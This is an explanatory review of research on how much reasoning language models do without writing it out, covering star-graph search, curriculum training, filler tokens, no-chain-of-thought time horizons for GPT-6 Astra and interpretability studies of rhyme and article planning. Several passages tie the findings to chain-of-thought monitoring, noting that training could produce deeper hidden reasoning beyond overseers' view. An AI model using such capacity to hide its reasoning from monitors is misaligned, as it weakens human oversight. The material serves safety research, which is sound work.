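The researchers then tried to train the small transformer to do the steps internally instead of writing them out. They trained it on the full written path, then removed the first number, then the first two, and so on until only the answer remained. On graphs with two branches, the network could now solve branches of up to six nodes without writing the steps, compared with three when it was trained only on the final answer. With three or more branches, it still managed only three nodes per branch. The limits of a small network therefore also matter, and with two branches the network may have used elimination.

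### How far a curriculum can go

In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model than any of the pretrained ones Xu and colleagues trained. The problems were logical proofs in simple English with made-up words, like "If Alice is a zorbi, then Alice is a …". The model had to name the next step of the proof immediately, with no chain of thought, and training supervised only that answer.

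Training started with problems that required up to eight steps of lookahead. Whenever the model got 98% of its recent problems right, the maximum rose by eight. Each stage also included problems with less lookahead, and the set of made-up words grew with the maximum. Trained this way, the model reached 98% accuracy on new problems with lookahead depths from 1 to 256.

An average over all these depths could hide only a few failures on the deepest problems. The deepest problems have only two branches, so guessing is right half the time. A model that solved everything else and guessed on the ten deepest levels would still score about 98%.

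The researchers also trained the same model without the curriculum, using the full range of depths from the start. It reached 98% when the maximum depth was 128 or less, but needed 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation as with the curriculum. With a maximum depth of 256, it stalled at about 45%. Mixing depths was therefore enough for maximum depths up to 128, and the gradual order mattered most at 256. The researchers did not train any model on a single fixed depth, so the experiment does not directly test the ceiling that Xu and colleagues found.

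The size of each increase mattered too. When the maximum rose by 32 at a time, progress stopped at 192, and with increases of 64 it stopped at 128. With increases of 1, progress did not stall but was much slower. Starting from a pretrained model also helped. With the same computation, Pythia-1.4B reached a depth of 63 starting from its pretrained weights and 23 starting from random ones.

Progress slowed as the problems got deeper. The researchers fitted curves to predict where it would stop, and estimated limits of 51, 82 and 235 steps for Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The estimate for the 1.4-billion model is fairly secure, because that model had already reached 75 steps and was hardly improving. The largest model had reached only 133 steps, so its estimate relies much more on the shape of the curve. Larger networks learned to search more easily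 with this curriculum, whereas Saparov and colleagues had found no such benefit from size.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives theoretical support for starting with easy problems. It proves that a simplified search agent can search much deeper trees after training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep. The proof concerns search over a series of actions, not lookahead within one forward pass.

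### How firm the limits are

The evidence for a five-step limit comes from few training runs and, for some models, very little data. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 graphs because fine-tuning a commercial model is expensive. Xu and colleagues reply that the open models failed just as abruptly with far more. The amount of data also cannot by itself explain how the models ranked, since Qwen3 32B went deeper than Qwen3 8B with a fifth as many graphs. But even 10,000 graphs is few compared with the hundreds of millions used in the experiments on small networks, and nobody has shown that a large model trained on that many would still fail at six steps.

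Luck may also matter. At five steps, Qwen3 32B succeeded with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four branches. The number of branches can hardly explain this pattern, and Saparov and colleagues found large differences between runs that varied only in their random starting weights. If a training run at six steps had a 20% chance of discovering the method, all five of a model's runs would fail about a third of the time. Repeating the runs with different random choices would give a firmer limit.

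OpenAI does not let users fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues' figure of seven for this model comes from putting solved examples in the prompt rather than from fine-tuning. The four other models they tested both ways reached the same depth with fine-tuning as with examples in the prompt, or one step more. GPT-5.4 might therefore reach eight after fine-tuning, but four models are a weak basis for a prediction.

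GPT-5.4's training data is also unknown, and may have included similar puzzles of many depths or solutions with the steps written out. Its result therefore shows how many steps it can execute, but is little evidence of what it could discover from final answers at one fixed depth. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so seven may no longer be the limit for its models.

The strict significance test also makes the limits look sharper than they are. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 counts as failing at six steps. Yet it scored above chance at all five branch counts, and with ten branches it got about 25 of 100 right, one short of the threshold. In total, it answered about 207 of 500 correctly, compared with about 138 expected from guessing. That difference is far too large to be luck, so the model had some ability at six steps even without examples.

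### Whether the puzzle measures planning

Tracing a branch backwards involves no choice, because each node has only one link towards the centre. Frydenlund argues that this tracing, not planning, makes the puzzle hard. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, small transformers had to list the two ends of every branch before giving the path. They often identified the first node of a branch correctly but could not name the node at its other end, although no choices remained. The transformers learned the whole task in only 4 of 80 runs.

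Star graphs are therefore a better test of how many dependent lookups a model can do without writing them down than of how well it compares options. Xu and colleagues call this "planning" because the model must work out later nodes before it can choose the first. But the puzzle lacks much of what makes planning hard in Sokoban or Blocksworld, where a move can close off other options.

The puzzle is also unusual in that its node numbers mean nothing, whereas real problems often contain clues that make some steps more likely than others. Xu and colleagues see the lack of clues as an advantage, since it leaves a model no shortcut that could hide a failure. Frydenlund thinks that meaningful names might make the paths much easier to reconstruct, and warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

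Huang and colleagues looked for effects beyond their synthetic problems by testing Qwen3-1.7B on 14 reasoning benchmarks. A model trained with the curriculum up to 48 steps beat one trained without it on 11 of them, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. On one version of ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, it scored 54.9% and the other model scored 40.6%. But its scores at earlier stages of the curriculum were 41.1%, 33.6% and 39.3%, so they did not rise steadily with the depth it had learned. Each result also comes from a single training run.

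Xu and colleagues argue that the limit they found supports monitoring a model's chain of thought. But the limit depends on how developers train their models. Small networks learned to look much further ahead when their training data mixed easy and hard problems, as ordinary training data does. Huang and colleagues also taught a 0.6-billion-parameter model to look 256 steps ahead without using written steps. A developer who rewarded immediate answers to gradually harder problems might unintentionally produce deeper latent reasoning.

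## Answering with no written reasoning: filler tokens and time horizons

Star graphs show how many steps a model can chain together on one artificial puzzle. To test a wider range of tasks, researchers give models maths problems, logic puzzles and factual questions, and require an immediate answer with no written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person three minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, estimates of that task length range from 8 minutes to an hour, but they rest on a guess about how it would do on longer tasks than it has been given.

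### Making a model answer at once

An ordinary language model will usually give only the answer if told to. Reasoning models are harder to test because they normally write a hidden reasoning trace before the visible reply. Some companies let users switch the trace off. With an openly available model, researchers can instead begin the reply with an empty trace, so that the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) did this in *Reading Between the Dots* with Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI.

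*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) set Astra's reasoning effort to low and told it to "emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply and stop". The prompt also forbade planning, checking and scratch work. OpenAI's interface reports how many hidden reasoning tokens the model used, and the count was zero for essentially every reply.

This check depends on OpenAI's count, because outsiders can't see the trace. Astra's mistakes are further evidence that it didn't write out its reasoning, since it failed some questions that should have been easy if it had.

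An immediate answer may still take more than one forward pass, because a surname can be several tokens long and a computer program hundreds, and the model can go on computing as it writes them. The researchers therefore separated 31 benchmarks with short answers from six that require longer output, such as code.

### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. They give the network more positions for computation before it answers.

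If a network has 60 layers and the prompt contains 100 filler tokens, such as dots, the network runs 100 × 60 = 6,000 extra layer computations. But no chain of dependent steps can pass through more than 60 layers, however many dots there are. A written reasoning step can carry a result back to the first layer for another pass, while a dot can't because it is the same whatever the network has computed. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes such tokens as adding width to the computation rather than depth.

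Filler tokens should therefore help most with problems that split into parts the network can work on in parallel. They may also help with a short chain of steps that already fits within the layers, for example by letting the network process different parts of the question at different positions. They can't help the network complete a chain that is too long for those layers.

Early tests found no benefit from filler tokens. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with dots, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common maths and question-answering tests. They then showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only after training on written reasoning for the same task, with steps that the network could do in parallel.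 *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also stresses that models need this kind of detailed supervision to use filler. Goyal and colleagues added "pause" tokens instead. Models improved on a range of benchmarks when the tokens were present from pretraining onwards, but results were mixed when they were added only in fine-tuning.

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without any known training of this sort. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which adding a count to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

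### What the network computes over the dots

Brauer and colleagues tested two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so they could also look at the activations. Each prompt began with five solved examples that contained filler. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
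| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet all worked about equally well as filler on the first task, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. This is expected if the network uses the filler positions to work on the question, since each position in these models can use only the text before it. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, improved only slightly on the letter task and did not improve on addition.

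The equations form a chain (51, 102, 81, 243, 164), so filler helps with some serial problems. This is compatible with the limit on depth, because a chain of four operations can fit into 60 layers.

The researchers examined the activations with the logit lens, which puts activations from the middle of the network straight through the final output step to show which token they would predict. When a model added two facts correctly, the first number appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so in those cases the model had retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

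When the model solved the equations with filler tokens, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as without filler, but spread over many positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation therefore looked more like an ordinary forward pass using extra positions than like an unwritten chain of thought. The researchers base this comparison on a visual summary of one task and don't claim that the two methods are different algorithms.

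A causal intervention showed that the models use information stored at the filler tokens. At each position, the network stores numbers that later positions can access through attention. The researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied only the stored numbers for 100 dots from one question into the other. The answer to the question they copied from typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's predictions, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. This low rate suggests that the model doesn't rely on the dots alone, as the final position can still attend to the question directly.

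The effect also depended on which filler positions were copied. In the sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region. Copying the other 41 had little effect.

The researchers chose all four tasks because a single word or number can express each intermediate value. The logit lens would miss a half-finished plan or a comparison between options if the network did not represent it in terms of words.

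### Turning scores into minutes

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to combine. A time horizon puts them on a common scale, the time that the tasks take people. Researchers record how long each task takes a person and whether the model solves it, then fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the logarithm of the time:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here P(t) is the model's probability of solving a task that takes a person time t, and s is how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the probability is one half.

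Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of 16-minute tasks. The curve through these points has s = 1 and h = 4 minutes, since 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and 1 / (1 + 16/4) = 0.2. The 4-minute horizon lies between the two lengths tested, so it can be estimated fairly well from the data.

If a better model solved 95% of the one-minute tasks and 80% of the 16-minute ones, the same calculation would give a horizon of just over three hours, although no task took longer than 16 minutes. If it solved 85% of the longer tasks, the horizon would be about 14 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the tasks, the estimate comes from extending the curve beyond the longest tasks tested, and a few extra correct answers can change it greatly.

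A model's time horizon is how long people need to do the tasks that the model solves in 50% of attempts. It doesn't mean that the model "thinks for" that long, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

### GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks

The researchers who estimated Astra's horizon used 37 benchmarks from their earlier paper, *Think Fast*. They weighted the benchmarks equally, corrected the scores for guessing and allowed for errors in the human times. By this method, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes. From data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models' horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

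Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
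| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no mistakes on the lookup task even with ten hops, the most tested. That is more than the seven steps GPT-5.4 managed on star graphs, although the tasks are different. The Tower of London, a puzzle from psychology, is closer to planning. The player moves coloured balls between pegs, one at a time, to reach a given arrangement. Astra nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score, but a curve fitted to this benchmark alone gives a horizon of only about 20 seconds.

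Some of the improvement could come from how the researchers ran the test. They wrote a new prompt for Astra that was better at drawing out immediate answers, and compared the results with GPT-5.5's published scores under the old prompt. They doubt that this affects the analysis, but they could have checked by running GPT-5.5 with the new prompt. They also collected only one answer per question from Astra, compared with eight from the earlier models.

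Filler raised Astra's scores on some tasks and lowered its score on another. A count to 500 raised its score on competition maths by about 12 points, and a count to 100 raised it by 9.5. On Hash, which the researchers list among the tasks that require serial reasoning, a count to 500 added less than four points to a score of 20%. The larger gain in maths is consistent with filler adding parallel rather than serial computation, though two benchmarks can't establish the pattern. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, a count to 10 lowered the score by 14 points.

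### Ten benchmarks that do not exist

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers faced the problem described in the worked example. The fitted horizon on the 31 short-answer benchmarks was 2.5 hours, but repeatedly resampling the data gave a 95% interval from 13 minutes to far longer than any task in the set.

They therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks to the data, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon fell from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to one hour. When they included the six benchmarks with longer answers, the horizon was 4.1 hours without the hypothetical tasks and 25.4 minutes with them. The researchers think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

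A reader of the post objected that assuming zero success on long tasks contradicts the logistic curve the assumption is meant to help. If the curve were right, it would already predict Astra's success rate on long tasks, and that rate would be above zero. With the published slope of 0.276, the curve for the real data implies success on about 52% of two-hour tasks and 27% of 96-hour tasks. Any reason for expecting zero therefore has to come from something other than the curve.

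The researchers replied that they can learn little from the curve when Astra solves nearly everything, and that they would be surprised if any model could do 32 hours of human work without writing out its reasoning. They also pointed to its low scores on short puzzles such as KenKen and sudoku, since it would presumably fail completely on longer ones. This argument is reasonable for puzzles, but weaker for tasks that take people a long time because they have to recall or read a lot of material, which a network can do in parallel.

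The result also depends on how many imaginary benchmarks one adds. Adding one at 32 hours gives a typical estimate of 1.6 hours. Adding three, at 32, 64 and 128 hours, lowers it to one hour, and adding 20 that start at one hour lowers it to 13 minutes. The researchers concede that the method is "not super principled" and that the real solution is to build longer tasks.

The researchers also tried leaving out every benchmark on which Astra's scores hardly varied, and got a horizon of 9.2 minutes. This is probably too low, because it discards Astra's best results. Sixteen benchmarks gave usable horizons of their own, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage, with a median of two to three minutes. That median also leaves out the tasks Astra had mastered, including some on which GPT-5.5 failed about half the time. Comparing it with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes,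 as the researchers recommend in one passage, would suggest no progress and miss Astra's gains on those tasks.

The 80% horizon, the length of task that Astra solves 80% of the time, depends much less on the assumption. It was 1 minute without the hypothetical benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them. Either way, without written reasoning, Astra reliably solves only tasks of up to a minute or two.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a similar 50% horizon in a separate test that used only competition maths. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the competition maths in the 37-benchmark study, Astra's horizon was 15 minutes by direct fit and 24 minutes by resampling, so the two studies roughly agree without any hypothetical tasks. Both may overstate what Astra can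 do in other subjects.

### Lengthening a question one link at a time

Time horizons mix many kinds of difficulty. In a smaller and less formal experiment, an independent tester wrote 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and gave each one to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on every prompt.

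One series of questions asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one a capital city's airport is named after. The easiest version names the city, Belgrade, and the others describe it less and less directly.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
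| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, but the samples are too small to measure the size of each drop. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The final 20% is 4 correct answers out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, which is still clearly below 62%. All the runs repeat the same few questions, so they measure how consistently Astra answers those questions, not how well it handles chains of that length in general.

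Results differed on other prompts. Astra always named the right physicist when the question identified his first name through the grain used to make sake. It still did so when the question described sake only as the national drink of a country with a red disc on its flag. Sol scored 0% and 5% on these two versions. Both models always failed a puzzle that required working out a cipher from one example.

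The tester estimated that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer any of the multi-hop questions in under two minutes. Astra's estimated time horizon is much longer than that, yet it often failed the longer questions. People may spend much of their time on other tasks doing work that a network can do in parallel, whereas the facts in a chain have to be recalled in order.

### Memory, skipped steps and loops

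The simplest explanation for Astra's scores is that its training data contained the test questions. AISI warned that contamination may have inflated its estimate, and competition problems are particularly likely to be online with their solutions. The filler result is some evidence that Astra wasn't only recalling answers, because a model shouldn't need to count to 500 before giving an answer it has memorised. The multi-hop questions are better evidence. The tester suspected contamination until Astra answered questions he had just made up. Contamination may still have inflated the maths scores, though, and the size of the horizon depends partly on them.

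Astra may also have skipped steps. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could guess the inventor without identifying the Danube or Belgrade. But Astra must have depended on the links at the start of the question at least some of the time, because adding more of them lowered accuracy from 100% to 20%. If it had always skipped them, the additions should have made no difference. In the physicist question, the longer description made no measurable difference, so that result doesn't show whether Astra worked through the extra link.

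The third explanation is that Astra may be a looped transformer, which runs through the same layers more than once, like the network that Zhang and colleagues built. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it a depth of 44 without the memory needed to store 44 separate layers. Unlike filler, looping adds steps in sequence. It also passes a full set of activations from one round to the next, whereas a written token can carry very little information.

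Shortly before the release, a press report claimed that Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, any extra depth seems too small to explain the results by itself.

Looping could still matter at the same depth, as it did in the two-hop experiments by Zhang and colleagues, because a second pass can look up facts stored in the early layers. Looping could therefore plausibly explain the multi-hop questions. It explains the Tower of London less well, because that puzzle requires the model to keep track of balls and pegs rather than look up stored facts.

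Training could have had the same effect without any change in design, as Huang and colleagues' curriculum did for a small standard model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra's training included anything similar. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train looped and standard models of equal depth on the same data and give both the same immediate-answer tests.

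## Rhyming couplets and the choice between "a" and "an"

In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a language model has to choose *an* before it writes *accountant*. The right choice suggests that the model had already predicted the noun, and a good rhyme suggests that it predicted the rhyming word even further ahead. Researchers can check these inferences in openly available models by reading and changing the activations. The checks support the inference for articles, at least in larger models. The results for rhymes conflict, mainly because the research groups require different evidence before they call something planning.

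### Why the right word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen tested articles with 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for *a*. A model that always wrote *a* would be right 77% of the time without predicting the noun. A correct *an*, as in *an accountant*, is more informative, but it can still be explained without planning. The model might have picked the article first and then a noun to match, since *a bookkeeper* would also have fit the description. Or it might have learned *an accountant* as a single unit.

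A rhyme is just as ambiguous as evidence of planning. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in *fright* and the model continues "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The model may have selected *night* early and written the line to end with it, or it may have written about fear until the line was nearly over and only then selected a word that fitted and rhymed with *fright*.

### Preparing for later words, or helping them by accident

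In a transformer, later positions use activations from earlier ones, so the computation at one token often helps with later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this. In pre-caching, the network computes features that do not help predict the next token but will help later, which makes its next-token prediction somewhat worse. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to be useful later.

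To tell the two apart, the researchers changed how networks learn. In ordinary training, an error in predicting a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions, which can teach the network to pre-cache. The researchers blocked these adjustments in what they call myopic training, so only errors in predicting the next token adjusted the computation at each position. Later positions could still use the results of that computation. If ordinary networks rely on pre-caching, they should do better than myopic ones. The researchers call this difference in performance the myopia gap.

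*Do language models plan for future tokens?* found strong evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task that a network can't solve without it. On ordinary text, a small GPT-2 model did about as well with myopic training as without, which suggests breadcrumbs rather than pre-caching. In the larger Pythia models, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size. *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that myopic training also made models worse at multiplying whole numbers. It describes the multiplication and Pythia experiments as unfinished at the time.

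Pre-caching is different from planning. A network that represents *accountant* to choose *an* is using that representation to predict the next token, so it need not sacrifice any accuracy on that token. A network could also store a rhyme sound at the start of a line, at the expense of accuracy on the next token, and not use it until the last word. That would be pre-caching but not planning, because the sound would not have influenced the rest of the line. The myopia gap is also an average over a lot of text, so it can't show whether a model planned a particular word.

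### The carrot and the rabbit

The couplet test comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In the study's main example, as Maar and colleagues describe it, Claude continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues broke the activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, they found features for *rabbit*. When they suppressed these, Claude ended the line with other words, such as *habit*, much more often. The rest of the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for *green*, Claude ended the line with *green*, although it doesn't rhyme.

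This is stronger evidence than a good rhyme, because when the researchers changed the representation of the last word, the words before it changed to fit. But it comes from a small number of examples in a model that nobody outside Anthropic can examine. The researchers also did not analyse the activations at the last word of the first line, which became important in later studies.

### Two conditions for latent planning

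Hanna and Ameisen turned this example into a definition. A model plans latently if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, at some point after the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce preceding words that prepare for it.

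Researchers may be able to find a later word in a model's activations even if the model didn't plan it. For example, a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, but its future outputs are predictable, so researchers could probably read them from its activations. The second condition excludes some cases that meet the first. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and already represents Austin when it reaches the word *Texas*. If removing that representation stops the model from writing *Austin*, the first condition holds. The second condition probably fails, because the model would have written *is* anyway.

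Hanna and Ameisen applied the definition to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose *a*. The 4B and 8B models sometimes wrote *an* where it was needed, and the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time. A second task used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose *is* or *are* before it gives the number. The 8B and 14B models always chose *is* correctly, while the smaller ones mostly failed. The small models still gave the correct number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so their failures were not due to arithmetic.

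The researchers then looked for features of the planned word that were active just before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero where a model had succeeded made a correct *an* less likely. Raising them to five times their normal strength where a model had failed made a correct *an* much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was *a*, which the model tends to write by default. Changing random features did not produce the same improvement.

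A feature for *accountant* might also favour *an* directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding the other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passed through intermediate features, including some that promote *a* or *an*. The idea that models treat article and noun as one long word is also hard to apply to "is 1", where the planned number affected the verb.

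The ability extends unevenly to other languages. In Spanish, no model wrote *la* in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and the researchers found few planning features to change. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like *head* in "four head of cattle". In a test of only ten sentences, the researchers replaced the features of the planned noun with those of another noun. The measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

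### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete couplets from 985 newly generated first lines. The 14B model produced a full rhyme in about 60% of cases and matched at least the vowel in about 80%.

The larger models worked out most rhymes only near the end of the second line. There, features that respond to the approaching line break directed attention back to the end of the first line, which retrieved the rhyme sound. Strengthening these features near the start of the second line made most models rhyme more than two tokens early. Weakening them caused the larger models to rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly.

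The researchers also weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the first condition held. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this change, and had the altered model complete both sets. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the earlier words written with the change had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

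The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, the 14B model had an active feature for *night* before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while models continued children's stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even the 14B model wrote the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text in only about 10% of cases.

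Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn backward planning late because it is demanding and ordinary training does little to encourage it. Teacher forcing may be part of the reason, since a model that wrongly predicts *a* is still given the correct *an* before it predicts the noun. Bachmann and Nagarajan also blamed teacher forcing for failures on star graphs. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output, where the model has to continue from its mistakes, may encourage planning more.

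### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method, which let them test 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds. To push a model from rhymes with *sick* towards rhymes with *pain*, they calculated a steering vector:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for lines ending in the *pain* sound − average activation for lines ending in the *sick* sound)

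They then added this vector to the activations at a single position near the end of the first line, in the layer where it worked best. For most models, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme had without steering.

To test whether the earlier words in a couplet's second line prepare for the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" was written to rhyme with *brick*. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word that rhymes with *brick* more often than chance would, the line itself favours the rhyme. All the models passed this test. Lines written while the model was steered towards a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one. The steered lines followed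 the same first lines as the normal ones but led to different rhymes, which helps to rule out the explanation that the first line's topic suggests both the words and the rhyme.

The researchers concluded that all of these models plan implicitly, including the smallest, which have 1 billion parameters. They also asked questions with answers such as *an eye* or *a heart*. Steering towards the other noun shifted the choice of article in the expected direction in all 23 models. This result is consistent with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models to write *an*, because a small shift in how often a model writes each article is much easier to produce than a correct choice.

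The steering vector might also have changed the article directly rather than through the noun. Maar and colleagues examined the same possibility for *is* and *are* in Gemma3 27B. On one question with the answer 3, steering made the model write *is* in 93% of its replies and *1* in 58%. When they gave the model *is* without steering, it never answered *1*, so the changed verb could not explain the changed number. But the overall results were less clear. On questions with the answer 1, steering changed the verb in 53% of cases and never changed the number, as would be expected if the vector acted on the verb alone.

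### Readable in many models, used in one

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where in the text language models store the rhyme. They compared two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break after it, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations. In general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words. In couplets, where the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did far better. These probes also did better than probes at the first word of the second line. The margin grew with model size and was clear in the largest model of each family.

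To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and "a sudden sense of fear" in the other. If activations copied from the *fear* run make the *fright* run end with a word like *appear*, they carry information that the model can use to choose the rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when activations from all layers were copied at one position.

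| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten other models, patching at the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Ma and Rui conclude that only Gemma-3-27B uses a plan stored there, and that the others rely on the rhyme word itself throughout. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads, which carry information between positions, accounted for most of this transfer. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is very large.

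### Why the studies disagree

The three groups looked for different things:

| Study | Evidence required | Models | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes the rhyme, and the words before it make that rhyme easier to reach | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line alone leads back to it | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Planning in all |
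| Ma and Rui | Patching at the line break changes the rhyme | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Planning only in Gemma-3-27B |

Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui mostly about interpretation. In almost all the models, both groups could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word. At the line break, Maar and colleagues got a strong effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B. The choice of intervention matters little, because Ma and Rui got the same pattern with steering vectors as with patching.

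They differ on whether an effect at the last word is evidence of a plan. Interventions there tend to work best in the early layers, where the activations still mostly represent the word itself, so changing them is much like replacing *brick* with *rain* in the prompt. A model that only looks back for a sound to match at the end of the second line would respond the same way. The line break has no sound, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere. Ma and Rui's stricter test is therefore better evidence that the model has prepared something in advance. But it can miss planning, because a model could use the rhyme word directly while choosing each word of the second line.

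The evidence for planning in all 23 models therefore depends on whether the second line leads to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found almost no such effect in Qwen-3, but their test was less sensitive because they were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when it completed the line, so the line's earlier words could add little. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only those earlier words could lead the model to the rhyme.

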